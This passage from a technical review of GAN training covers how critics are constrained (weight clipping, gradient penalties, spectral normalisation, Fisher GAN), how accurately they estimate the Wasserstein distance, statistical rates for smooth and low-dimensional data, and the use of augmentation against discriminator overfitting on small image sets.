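| Critic | FID with 16 filters | FID with 64 filters |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 86.5 | 32.0 |
| MMD, kernel based on Euclidean distance | 104.9 | 35.3 |
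| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 292.8 | 41.4 |

The kernel helped most when the network was small. On 160-by-160 faces, the rational quadratic kernel scored 20.6 and the Wasserstein GAN 29.2. The reported standard deviations account for which images were scored but not for variation between training runs.

The learned network needs its own limit, and earlier experiments applied the gradient penalty to the kernel critic. Arbel, Bińkowski and colleagues (2018) argue in *On gradient regularizers for MMD GANs* that controlling the critic's gradient is vital for a sensible loss. They replaced the penalty with an exact constraint and proved that the resulting loss is continuous.

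A fixed kernel is still useful for evaluation. Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the squared MMD between the image features that the FID also uses. Between CIFAR-10's training and test images, the KID was close to zero with only 2,000 images, while the FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 because its estimate is biased. FIDs are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of images, and even then the bias can reverse a ranking.

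### A slope limit is not enough

Most limits on deep critics are meant to control the slope, because the Wasserstein distance requires 1-Lipschitz critics. But if only the slope is limited, ReLU networks can still approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Maxima and minima of linear functions with slope at most one are enough for this approximation, and a large enough network can compute them exactly. The class of ReLU networks of any size with slope at most one therefore has the same n^(−1/d) rate as the class of all 1-Lipschitz functions.

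The memorising convex critic, whose slope never exceeds one, is one such network. A tighter slope limit would only multiply all distances by the same factor. To generalise better, the class also needs a limit on the number or size of the weights.

### Weight clipping

After every update, the original Wasserstein GAN clips its critic's weights, resetting any weight outside the interval [−c, c] to the nearer end. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) suggests c = 0.01. Clipping limits the critic's slope, because a layer with m inputs and n outputs can multiply a vector's length by at most c√(mn).

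*Wasserstein GAN* calls weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the clipping limit c is large, the weights can take a long time to reach it, which makes the critic slow to train. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) reports two further problems.

The first problem is that gradients vanish or explode. In 12-layer networks trained on points arranged in a spiral, with c set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. A rough calculation shows why c is hard to choose. If a ReLU layer has 512 units, half of them active, and every weight is c or −c at random, the gradient changes by a factor of about 16c per layer. Over 12 layers, c = 0.01 shrinks the gradient to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and c = 0.1 makes it about 280 times larger.

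Clipped critics also tend to be too simple. In tests on two-dimensional data, with the generated distribution fixed as the real data plus Gaussian noise, clipped critics missed the finer structure of the data even when trained to the optimum. Most of their weights ended up at c or −c. Clipping thus keeps the class small but wastes much of the network's capacity.

### Gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues proposed penalising the slope directly. Their critic D minimises

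E_ν D − E_μ D + λ E( |∇D(x̂)| − 1 )²,

with λ = 10. Each point x̂ lies at a random position on the line between a real and a generated sample. The target slope is one because of a property of the best 1-Lipschitz critic. If optimal transport moves x to y, this critic has slope one along the line from x to y, wherever it is differentiable. However, training draws its lines between random pairs, not between the pairs that optimal transport would match.

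The method, WGAN-GP, made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random architectures, varying depth, width, activation function and normalisation, and trained each on 32-by-32 ImageNet photographs with both WGAN-GP and the original GAN objective. The table shows how many architectures exceeded a given Inception Score.

| Score above | Only original GAN | Only WGAN-GP | Both | Neither |
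|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 88 | 110 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 147 | 42 | 11 |
| 7 | 1 | 104 | 5 | 90 |

They caution that they chose this range of architectures to show where the method works well. With equivalent architectures, image quality was similar to the original GAN's, but the added stability let them use deeper networks. One of these reached an Inception Score of 7.86 on CIFAR-10 without labels, a record at the time.

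The penalty does not impose a strict bound. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) notes that it acts only at the sampled points, leaving much of the space unchecked. *Point Cloud GAN* (2018) points out that the resulting value may not be a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance, and suggests adding weight clipping with a large threshold c to restore that guarantee.

Even at the sampled points, a critic can exceed the target slope if the gain outweighs the penalty. If the two means are a distance g apart in the direction of a linear critic, its slope s is chosen to maximise gs − λ(s − 1)², which gives s = 1 + g/(2λ). With λ = 10, the slope is 1.05 for g = 1 but 3 for g = 40.

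The penalty also applies to slopes below one. If the generator matches the data, the ideal critic is flat, but a flat critic receives a penalty of 10 while a linear critic with slope one receives none. The critic can therefore keep pushing the generator away from the correct solution. Zero-centred penalties are designed to avoid this problem. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, also argue for a weaker penalty. Gulrajani and colleagues compared their penalty with one that applies only to slopes above one and found no statistically significant difference.

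The gradient penalty also does not prevent overfitting. When Gulrajani and colleagues trained large networks on only 1,000 handwritten digits, the critic's loss on the training images diverged from its loss on unseen images. The same happened with weight clipping.

### Spectral normalisation

The spectral norm σ(W) of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) replaces each matrix by

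W / σ(W),

so that no layer can lengthen a vector. If the activation functions also have slope at most one, the slope of the whole network is at most one everywhere, not just at sampled points. As the review *Deep Generative Modelling* (2021) explains, training estimates σ(W) cheaply by power iteration. This method multiplies a random vector alternately by W and its transpose, and the vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most.

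The true slope can be far below one, because different layers may stretch different directions. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 1, both have spectral norm one, but together they shrink every vector tenfold. The usual two-unit network for |x|, max(0, x) + max(0, −x), also loses slope. Both its weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so normalising them turns the output into |x|/2, which gives only half the Wasserstein distance between a point at 0 and an even split between −1 and +1.

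According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022), spectral normalisation greatly improved results on ImageNet. On two smaller image collections, it matched or outperformed clipping, gradient penalties and several other normalisation methods. *Deep Generative Modelling* adds that the method let GANs scale to datasets with thousands of classes and improved image quality with many different losses. This suggests that the benefit does not depend on approximating the Wasserstein distance. The review also links a sharp rise in the layers' spectral norms to discriminator overfitting, and a large fall to mode collapse.

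### Norm-based bounds for networks

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bound by Bartlett and colleagues may help explain the success of spectral normalisation. It replaces the number of weights with their size. Consider a network with L weight matrices and activation functions of slope at most one. Let s_i limit the spectral norm of matrix i, let b_i limit the sum of the lengths of its rows, and let W be the largest number of rows or columns in any matrix. The bound depends on

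R = √(log(2W²)) × (s₁ × … × s_L) × ( Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

For data in the unit ball, the Rademacher complexity is at most

(12R/√m) × ( 1 + log(√m/(3R)) ),

provided √m is at least 3R. The number of weights no longer appears directly. Spectral normalisation sets every s_i to one, so the product cannot grow with depth, but the row lengths b_i can still grow with width.

For example, take a critic for CIFAR-10 images with four hidden layers of 512 units and one output.

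1. If the rows of each hidden matrix have length one and are at right angles to each other, its spectral norm is 1 and its b_i is 512. For the output layer, b_i is 1.
2. Since 512^(2/3) is 64, the sum in the last factor is 4 × 64 + 1 = 257, and its power 3/2 is about 4,120.
3. With W = 3,072, the first factor is about 4.1, so R is about 17,000.

This critic's scores lie between −1 and 1, so its complexity cannot exceed 1, and the bound improves on that limit only after about 560 billion samples. If only a few rows have substantial length, R is much smaller. But spectral normalisation does not force the weights into this form, so the bound explains at most part of the method's success.

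### Fisher GAN

Mroueh and Sercu (2017), in *Fisher GAN*, limit the critic's scores instead of its slope. Their distance is

sup over f of ( E_μ f − E_ν f ) / √( ½E_μ f² + ½E_ν f² ).

Doubling all scores doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so a critic cannot raise the ratio by scaling up its scores. Centring the scores on zero does raise it. If a critic gives every real image 3 and every generated image 1, the ratio is 2/√5, or 0.89. Subtracting 2 from every score raises the ratio to 2, the largest possible value. In practice, training fixes the average squared score at one, using a penalty whose strength adjusts automatically.

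If f can be any function, the result is a version of the chi-squared distance,

√( ∫ (p − q)² / ((p + q)/2) dx ),

where p and q are the densities of real and generated data. Like total variation, this distance takes its maximum value, here 2, for any two samples with no point in common, so the limit on squared scores does not prevent memorisation. For restricted classes, Mroueh and Sercu give a statistical error of order 1/√n, plus an approximation error that depends on how closely the class can match the ideal critic.

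Fisher GAN was faster than WGAN-GP because it does not compute a gradient penalty. With the same type of deep network on CIFAR-10, Fisher GAN had an Inception Score of 7.90 without labels, against 7.86 for WGAN-GP. With labels, Fisher GAN scored 8.16 and WGAN-GP scored 8.42. Fisher GAN's critic overfitted somewhat on CIFAR-10 but not on the much larger set of bedroom photographs.

Mroueh and Sercu also tested how much the critics had learned about the images by training a classifier on the critics' features with only 1,000 labelled examples. The error rate was 69% with a clipped critic and 36% with a comparable Fisher critic, which supports the criticism that clipping wastes capacity. Changes to the normalisation and the form of the critic lowered the error rate further, to 20%.

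### How well trained critics estimate the Wasserstein distance

In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) measured the error directly. They used linear programming to calculate the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21. They then trained WGAN-GP critics for 300,000 steps on batches of 64 images, whereas real GAN training allows only a few critic steps before the generator changes.

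Because the penalty lets slopes exceed one, each critic's estimate was divided by its steepest slope at the sampled points. The resulting estimates were about ten times too small across a range of settings. In a two-dimensional test with eight Gaussians, the true distance at the end of training was 6.9 times the estimate.

Dividing by the critic's steepest slope is necessary for a valid comparison, but one steep spot can then spoil an otherwise good critic's distance estimate. The generator is less affected because it uses only the critic's slope at its own samples. *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* (2022) therefore assesses the accuracy of the distance and of this slope separately, and constructs image distributions for which both are known.

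More accurate critics are available. *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (2019) compared clipping and gradient penalties with the c-transform, which requires no limit on the network f. It scores each generated image y by

f^c(y) = min over real images x of ( |x − y| − f(x) ),

and maximises E_μ f + E_ν f^c. For any f, f(x) + f^c(y) is at most |x − y|, so the total cannot exceed the transport cost between the two batches. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the comparison on faces. The c-transform estimated the distance between batches very accurately but produced blurry faces, while WGAN-GP estimated it badly and produced realistic ones. WGAN-GP's loss did not even fall as its images improved.

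They give two explanations. The first is that each batch contains few images. On average, a batch of real faces was closer to a batch of copies of the average face, at a distance of 47.9, than to another batch of real faces. A batch of cluster centres was closer still, at 39.4. They proved that, for any k, the k cluster centres that minimise the average distance to the data form, when suitably weighted, the closest k-point distribution to the data. The blurry faces resembled such centres.

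Larger batches would not be a practical solution. Extrapolation suggests that an error of 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples for Gaussians in 20 dimensions, which is roughly the intrinsic dimension of common image collections.

Their second explanation is that the Wasserstein distance compares images pixel by pixel, so a small shift in lighting can increase the distance more than a different face does. To separate this from the sampling problem, they used the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance. With strong smoothing, 500 samples were enough to estimate it well in the 20-dimensional test. They also computed it exactly for each batch, without training a critic. The generated faces were still blurry and lacked variety.

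This is good evidence against using transport distances between batches of pixels as a training loss. It is weaker evidence against the Wasserstein distance itself, which is zero only for the true distribution. Strong smoothing turns the Sinkhorn divergence into an MMD with a fixed kernel, which has difficulty with images, so the blurriness may come partly from the smoothing.

Stanczuk and colleagues attribute the success of WGAN-GP to controlling the critic's slope and to well-chosen settings. In a small test with eight Gaussians, a strict slope limit also improved the original GAN, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence does not require one. They also cite a large 2017 comparison of several GAN losses, in which the original GAN could come close to WGAN-GP when 100 settings were tried for each loss. This is compatible with the test of 200 architectures, because each method in that test used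 fixed settings. A gradient penalty may not improve the best achievable result much, but it makes good results easier to reach.

### Recent GANs

According to the 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence*, the practical ways to control a Wasserstein critic's slope are clipping, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, but none of them removes mode collapse or guarantees that training finds the best critic. Spectral normalisation remains in use in specialised applications. For example, *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026) uses it in a GAN that designs curved structures, to keep the discriminator's gradients from exploding or vanishing. The image generators StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 use a zero-centred gradient penalty.

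## Large critic classes with smooth or low-dimensional data

A very large critic class does not always generalise badly. The n^(−1/d) rate limits how closely any n points can approximate a distribution in Wasserstein distance, but a generator can also produce samples between the training points. If the data have a smooth density or lie near a low-dimensional surface, the required sample size can in principle fall from an impossible number to that of an ordinary dataset. This requires either a generator that cannot copy the training set or training on a blurred version of the data. The right network sizes also depend on properties of the data that are unknown in practice.

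### Smooth densities

A function has smoothness α if, roughly speaking, its first α derivatives exist and stay within fixed limits. Suppose the data have a density of smoothness α on the d-dimensional unit cube, and the critics in the IPM have smoothness β. With β = 1 the IPM is close to the Wasserstein distance, and with β = 0 the critics include all functions bounded by one. Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, showed that the worst-case error of the best possible method is of order

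n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is larger.

Statisticians call this the minimax rate. Singh and colleagues studied the same problem in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Adversarial Losses* (2018), including the harder case where the smoothness is unknown. In 2019, Uppal, Singh and Póczos extended the rate to Besov classes, which also contain functions that are smooth except in a few places.

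A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Blur the sample over a distance h.

1. Blurring removes details of the density that are finer than h. These have a size of about h^α, and critics of smoothness β can give them a weight of at most about h^β. The resulting error is h^(α+β).
2. A cell of width h contains about nh^d sample points, so chance changes the count by a fraction of about 1/√(nh^d). Critics can weight this by h^β too, which gives an error of h^β/√(nh^d).
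3. The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2α+d)), and each is then n^(−(α+β)/(2α+d)).

When β is above d/2, coarse details contribute most of the sampling error, and the rate is n^(−1/2).

The case β = 0 is the best argument for large classes. Functions bounded by one can perfectly separate any sample from its source, so the raw sample never gets closer to μ as n grows. Other estimators can converge under the same critics. In ten dimensions with α = 2, the minimax rate is n^(−1/7), so an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁷ samples with constants set to one. The unrestricted class therefore fails because the raw sample is used as the estimate, not because of the class alone.

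Liang applied this to GANs whose discriminator can be any function of smoothness β. If training compares the generator with a suitably blurred sample, the excess error shrinks at the minimax rate for any generator class. With the raw sample, the guaranteed rate is only the larger of n^(−β/d) and about n^(−1/2). One practical way to blur the sample is to add Gaussian noise to every batch of real images, which is called instance noise. Liang describes it as a way to prevent the generator from memorising the data.

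Smoothness alone is not enough for images, though. With d = 3,072, α = 2 and 50,000 samples, the best blur width h in the rough calculation is 0.996, which is almost as wide as the cube and would erase the images. To reach even the rate n^(−1/4) in Wasserstein distance, the density would need more than 1,500 derivatives.

### Four sources of error

Guarantees for neural networks have to cover approximation error as well as sampling error. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) divided the error into generator approximation, discriminator approximation and statistical error. In *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) split the statistical error into one part for the data and one for the noise. Jiao and colleagues use the resulting four-part division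 in their 2026 review.

The decomposition involves a critic class F used in training and a benchmark critic class H that defines the distance of interest. Suppose that every function in H lies within *a* of some critic in F. Let G be the set of distributions the generator can produce, ν_n the one that training returns, and ε the training tolerance. Then d_H(μ, ν_n) is at most ε plus the following four terms.

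| Source of error | Term | What makes it small |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator approximation | 2*a* | Critics in F close to every function in H |
| Generator approximation | Smallest d_F(μ̂_n, ν) over ν in G | A generator that can fit the sample |
| Sampling of data | The smaller of d_F(μ, μ̂_n) and d_H(μ, μ̂_n) | More data |
| Sampling of noise | Twice the largest sampling error of any critic applied to any generator | More noise draws |

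The third term matters most for large classes because the benchmark class can control it even when F is much larger. The argument has three steps, and this version uses exact averages over the noise.

1. The triangle inequality for d_H gives d_H(μ, ν_n) ≤ d_H(μ, μ̂_n) + d_H(μ̂_n, ν_n). The first term on the right does not involve F.
2. Replacing each benchmark function by its nearest critic in F gives d_H(μ̂_n, ν_n) ≤ d_F(μ̂_n, ν_n) + 2*a*.
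3. The distance d_F(μ̂_n, ν_n) is the training loss, which is within ε of the smallest value that any generator can reach.

The critics in F thus compare the sample only with the generator's output, not with the distribution the sample came from. Replacing the critics first and then applying the triangle inequality for d_F gives the same bound with d_F(μ, μ̂_n) in place of d_H(μ, μ̂_n). Both bounds hold, so the smaller one can be used.

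Huang and colleagues' main theorem allows F to be very large. For the bounded Lipschitz distance, their construction allows critics with slopes of order n log² n, almost six million for n = 50,000. The bound uses the sampling error of the 1-Lipschitz functions instead of the sampling error of F, which could be enormous. If the number of noise draws is finite, the theorem requires more than n² of them. Jiao and colleagues add that the discriminator can have any width above a minimum if the limit on its size is replaced by a limit on its weights, which grows like n^((d+1)/d).

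The theorem's weak point is the generator term, which measures how well the generator can fit the sample rather than μ. This term is zero because the generator can copy the training set by dividing a one-dimensional noise input into n intervals and sending nearly all of each interval to one training point. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof essentially shows that a GAN learns no more slowly than the empirical distribution. A generator that only copies also meets this guarantee, so the theorem does not show that a large discriminator class can lead to anything better than memorisation.

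If the generator cannot fit the sample, the generator term can be as large as the smallest d_F(μ, ν) plus d_F(μ, μ̂_n), which brings back the sampling error of F. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with 50,000 training points, suppose the generator could produce only the true distribution or a constant output at the origin. Training with all 1-Lipschitz critics would choose the constant because it is closer to the sample, so preventing copying does not by itself ensure good generalisation.

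### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. If data with d coordinates lie on a set of intrinsic dimension k, about r^(−k) balls of radius r cover the set, whatever the value of d. The data-side sampling error depends only on the critics' values on this set, so the relevant metric entropy grows with k instead of d. Huang and colleagues showed that the rate improves from n^(−β/d) to n^(−β/k), or n^(−1/2) if that is larger, up to a logarithm.

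The theorem also allows data that lie near the set, but noise adds a fixed amount to the bound. For the bounded Lipschitz distance, this amount is 2√V, where V is the average squared length of the noise. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range, V is 0.31 and the added error is 1.1. The largest possible distance is 2, so the guarantee is almost useless even when a viewer would barely notice the noise.

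The size of the networks is an even bigger obstacle. Huang and colleagues approximate the benchmark functions on the entire d-dimensional cube, not just near the data, so their theorem requires the discriminator's width times its depth to be of order n^(d/(2k)), up to logarithms. With d = 3,072, k = 10 and n = 50,000, this is more than 10⁷⁰⁰. The curse of dimensionality now affects the size of the network instead of the number of images. A smaller discriminator might achieve the same rate, but the theorem does not show that one can.

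### Generators that cannot copy

Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, combined smoothness with low dimension. In their main model, a map of smoothness α + 1 turns uniform noise on a k-dimensional torus (a cube with opposite faces joined) into data. The map is one-to-one and stretches the noise by at least a fixed factor in every direction, and its image does not bend too sharply or come too close to itself. The data then have a density of smoothness α on a smooth surface.

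For this model they constructed generator and discriminator networks with an error of order

n^(−(α+β)/(2α+k)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is larger,

up to logarithmic factors. One trained GAN achieves this for all β from 1 to α + 1, and no method has a faster worst-case rate.

The table gives the sample size needed for a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 in an example where the data have 3,072 coordinates, intrinsic dimension 10 and α = 2. It sets all constants to one and ignores logarithms.

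| Assumption about the data | Rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | n^(−1/3072) | 10³⁰⁷² |
| Density with α = 2 in all 3,072 dimensions | n^(−3/3076) | 10¹⁰²⁵ |
| Intrinsic dimension 10, no smoothness | n^(−1/10) | 10¹⁰ |
| Intrinsic dimension 10 and α = 2 | n^(−3/14) | 46,000 |

The last figure is slightly below the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. An earlier GAN bound (Chae, 2022) has the rate n^(−α/(2α+k)), which would require 10⁷ samples in the same example.

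The figure of 46,000 is not a prediction for real images. The constants still depend on the number of coordinates, and a single factor of log n would raise the bound at n = 50,000 from 0.1 to about 1.1. The requirement is also sensitive to the intrinsic dimension k, rising to 10⁸ at k = 20, a value Stanczuk and colleagues considered typical of common image collections.

Stéphanovitch and colleagues train on the raw sample. Huang and colleagues had argued that a GAN trained this way cannot benefit from a smooth density, because the sample itself is not smooth. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues allow generators that can copy the sample, whereas Stéphanovitch and colleagues allow only smooth ones. The minimum stretch also rules out the constant generator.

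With smooth generators, a weaker discriminator is enough. Stéphanovitch and colleagues proved that if the data and the generator both meet their conditions, then, up to logarithms, the distance for critics of smoothness β is at most

(distance for critics of smoothness α + 1)^((α+β)/(2α+1)).

In the example, the smoother critics have smoothness 3. For n = 46,000, the distance they define shrinks to n^(−5/14), or 0.022. Raising this to the power 3/5 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1.

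The same step would fail for a generator that copies the training set. At the general rates, the copy's distance from μ under the smoother critics is about n^(−3/10), or 0.04. The inequality would then give a Wasserstein distance of about 0.145, but the rate n^(−1/10) gives 0.34. Very smooth critics barely detect that the copy consists of separate points, so they are reliable only if the generator cannot produce such a distribution.

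The discriminator class in this theorem is also far smaller than the class of all functions with the required smoothness. Its metric entropy at resolution 1/n is at most of order n^(k/(2α+k)), which is about 2,300 for the 50,000 images in the example. Stéphanovitch and colleagues explain that this small class in effect smooths the data, because it cannot easily distinguish a set of points from a smooth distribution. Their theorem is therefore better evidence for a well-chosen restriction than for a large discriminator class.

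Bai and colleagues used the log density ratio as a critic. A bound by Liang requires the discriminator to be able to approximate this ratio between the data and every distribution in the generator class. A larger generator class may contain a better match for the data, but it also gives the discriminator more ratios to approximate, which is a further reason to consider the two networks together.

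### Surfaces of unknown shape

A torus is a restrictive model. For example, it is connected, so a continuous generator cannot map noise from it onto two separate surfaces. *Generative model for optimal density estimation on unknown manifold* (Stéphanovitch, 2025) removed this limitation by using several generator maps. Each map sends Gaussian noise to one part of the surface, and the method samples from the parts in learned proportions. It fits the parts together by adapting a technique by Fefferman and colleagues for reconstructing a smooth surface from points.

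This estimator achieves the minimax rate for every β ≥ 1. Its construction first obtains an error of n^(−1/2) for critics of smoothness k/2, then uses smoothness to derive the rates for other critics. In experiments on synthetic and real data, it was competitive with or better than a Wasserstein GAN and a diffusion model. Stéphanovitch also cites two 2024 papers that prove minimax rates for diffusion models, which do not need a discriminator. But the number of separate networks their estimators train grows like log n.

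The surface can have any shape as long as it has no edge, and the density of the data on it must be smooth and stay above a fixed positive level. Image collections can easily violate both conditions. A set of photographs that ranges from completely dark to fully lit has an edge at each end, and the density may be close to zero near unusual images.

### Choosing the sizes and training the networks

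The fast rates require classes of the right size, which depends on α and k. For 50,000 images with k = 10, the limit on the metric entropy is about 8,200 if α = 1 and about 410 if α = 4. The 2025 method treats the smoothness of the density as known. Someone training a GAN could try several sizes and compare the results on new images, but the comparison requires a distance. Liang reports a later result that, for β below d/2, estimating the distance between two smooth distributions is nearly as hard as estimating a distribution.

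All these GAN guarantees assume that training solves the min-max problem exactly or within a known tolerance ε. Huang and colleagues point out that larger networks reduce the approximation error but may be harder to train, which could increase ε. For regression, Jiao and colleagues present guarantees that cover training many small networks in parallel by gradient descent. Their GAN theorem does not analyse training and takes ε as given.

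### Data from a single trajectory

Generative models of turbulence often learn from one long simulation instead of independent samples. Starting many simulations takes a lot of computation, because each must run for some time before the flow settles into its typical behaviour. Kühl and Gottschalk (2026) proved in *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* that a GAN can still learn the long-run distribution of states if the system is sufficiently chaotic.

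Kühl and Gottschalk's bound on the Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same four sources of error. Only the error from the data needs a new argument, because the noise draws are still independent. For a broad class of systems, time averages converge to averages over the long-run distribution, but this result doesn't give a rate of convergence. They therefore assume that large deviations of a sample average are exponentially unlikely, as they are for independent data. Their representative example is chaotic systems with a structure called a Young tower.

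Dependence between samples need not change the rate at which the error shrinks, as a simple chaotic system shows. The first state is a random number between 0 and 1, and each later state is the fractional part of twice the previous one. Each state determines the next exactly, but the correlation between two states halves with every step between them. The average of n successive states has about three times the variance of an average of n independent draws, so about three times as much data makes up for the dependence, and the error still shrinks like 1/√n.

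The generators in the theorem are smooth one-to-one maps of the unit cube onto itself with smooth inverses, so they cannot copy the training set. The discriminators include every density ratio that these generators can produce, which removes both approximation errors. The divergence then shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as for independent data.

This rate requires very smooth critics. Even for independent data, the sampling error over all critics of a given smoothness shrinks this fast only if the smoothness is at least about d/2. For a simulation state with 3,072 values, the critics would need more than 1,500 derivatives. The theorem also requires a density that is positive everywhere on the cube. Systems that lose energy, such as turbulent flows, typically settle on a lower-dimensional set, so their full state has no such density, although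 a few measurements of the state may have one.

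## Discriminators that overfit small image sets

Discriminators in practical GANs often have millions of weights but only a few thousand training images, which they memorise. In experiments, randomly transforming the images before they reach the discriminator helped far more than limiting the discriminator's size, slope or scores. Stopping training early also limits memorisation, but only if the discriminator class responds weakly to sampling noise.

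### The held-out score test

To detect overfitting, one can set some real images aside and compare the discriminator's scores on them with its scores on the training images. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) gives the usual measure,

E φ(D(x_train)) − E φ(D(x_test)),

where φ is the logarithm or leaves the score unchanged.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, tracked the discriminator's scores while training StyleGAN2, a leading image GAN, on subsets of the 70,000 face photographs in FFHQ. The scores of training images and generated images overlapped at first but then drifted apart, and held-out photographs began to score like generated images. The FID improved early on, then started to worsen at about the point where the overlap disappeared. This happened sooner with smaller training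 sets.

*Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in BigGAN, another large image GAN. With 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10, the discriminator soon classified nearly all training images correctly, but its accuracy on held-out images fell below 30%. This is worse than guessing, as would be expected if it labelled most held-out images as generated. The gap between training and held-out accuracy kept growing even with the full training set, although BigGAN uses spectral normalisation.

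A separate test checks whether the generator copies training images. It divides the average distance from a held-out image to its nearest training image by the same average for generated images. A ratio above one suggests memorisation, but this can mislead in high dimensions. For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with 50,000 training points, the distance to the nearest training point is about 1.3 from a fresh point and about 0.95 from the origin. A generator that always outputs the origin has copied nothing, yet its ratio is about 1.4.

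### FID and the number of training images

The table gives the median FID over three training runs by Karras and colleagues, with and without their adaptive augmentation. They compared generated faces with the whole collection, even when they trained on only a subset. For the last row, they added a mirror image of every photograph.

| Training images | No augmentation | Adaptive augmentation |
|---|---|---|
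| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 10,000 | 30.74 | 8.13 |
| 30,000 | 12.31 | 5.46 |
| 70,000 | 5.28 | 4.30 |
| 140,000 | 3.71 | 3.81 |

With augmentation, 5,000 photographs gave a better FID than 30,000 without it.

Karras and colleagues also calculated the FID of a generator that copies its training subset. With 1,000 photographs, a GAN trained with adaptive augmentation only matched the copying generator, so its FID of about 21 is not evidence that it learned more than its training images. With 20,000 or more photographs, the copying generator's FID is close to zero, so a low FID does even less to rule out copying.

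The problem is worse in Zhao and colleagues' tests with 100 training images, where they computed the FID against the training set. For 100 portraits of Barack Obama, augmentation improved the FID from 80.20 to 46.87, but a generator that copied the training images would have scored almost zero. As separate evidence against copying, they showed smooth transitions between generated faces and compared the faces with their nearest training images.

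### Adaptive augmentation

Image classifiers commonly train on rotated, shifted or recoloured copies of their data. If a GAN's training set contains such copies, the generator learns to produce altered images too. Karras and colleagues instead transformed every image the discriminator received, real or generated, including during generator updates.

This works if the transformation is invertible at the level of distributions, meaning the distribution of transformed images determines the original distribution. Individual images need not be recoverable. For example, turning a random 90% of images black is acceptable, because the remaining 10% still follow the original distribution.

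Suppose each image, with probability p, is turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random.

- With p = 0.8 and upright photographs, 40% of the transformed images are upright and 20% have each other orientation. The generator can match these shares only by producing upright images.
- With p = 1, every orientation has a share of 25% whatever the generator produces, so it may generate faces that lie on their side.

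In experiments, generated images always had the right orientation as long as p stayed below about 0.85.

The best p depends on the amount of data. Strong augmentation worked best with 2,000 photographs, but with 140,000 every type of augmentation did harm. Karras and colleagues therefore adjusted p during training, using one of two measures of overfitting:

r_v = (E D_train − E D_validation) / (E D_train − E D_generated), and r_t = E sign(D_train).

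The first measure, r_v, is 0 if held-out images score the same on average as training images and 1 if they score the same as generated ones. For example, average scores of 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated images give r_v = 0.75. The second measure, r_t, needs no held-out images and is 0 if half of the training images have positive scores and 1 if all do. Adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA) uses r_t in a simple control loop.

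1. Start with p = 0.
2. After every four batches, which contain 256 images in total, compute r_t.
3. If r_t is above 0.6, meaning that more than 80% of training images have positive scores, raise p by a fixed amount. If it is below 0.6, lower p by the same amount, but not below zero.

Each adjustment to p is small enough that p takes about 500,000 images to rise from 0 to 1. Either measure gave better results than the best fixed p, which tended to be too strong at the start of training and too weak at the end.

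According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), ADA prevented overfitting even on small datasets. But in Karras and colleagues' own results with 2,000 photographs, ADA's loop eventually applied the transformations almost all the time, beyond the safe limit, and the FID began to worsen once p, the probability of applying them, passed about 0.5.

On CIFAR-10 with class labels, ADA lowered the FID from 6.96 to 3.49, and changes to the architecture lowered it further to 2.42. Karras and colleagues conclude that even CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 images, is a limited dataset for a GAN.

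### Differentiable augmentation

Zhao and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method, DiffAugment, which uses fixed transformations instead of a control loop. It shifts each image, changes its colours and masks a random square. They used CIFAR-10 to test where the transformations have to be applied.

| Images transformed | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
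| Real and generated images, in discriminator updates only | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, in all updates | 8.59 |

Transforming only the real images taught the generator to reproduce the masks and odd colours. When the generator updates omitted the transformations, the discriminator classified transformed images with over 90% accuracy but recognised fewer than 10% of untransformed generated images. The generator therefore received no useful gradient. The transformations must be differentiable to be included in the generator updates, because gradients have to pass back through them.

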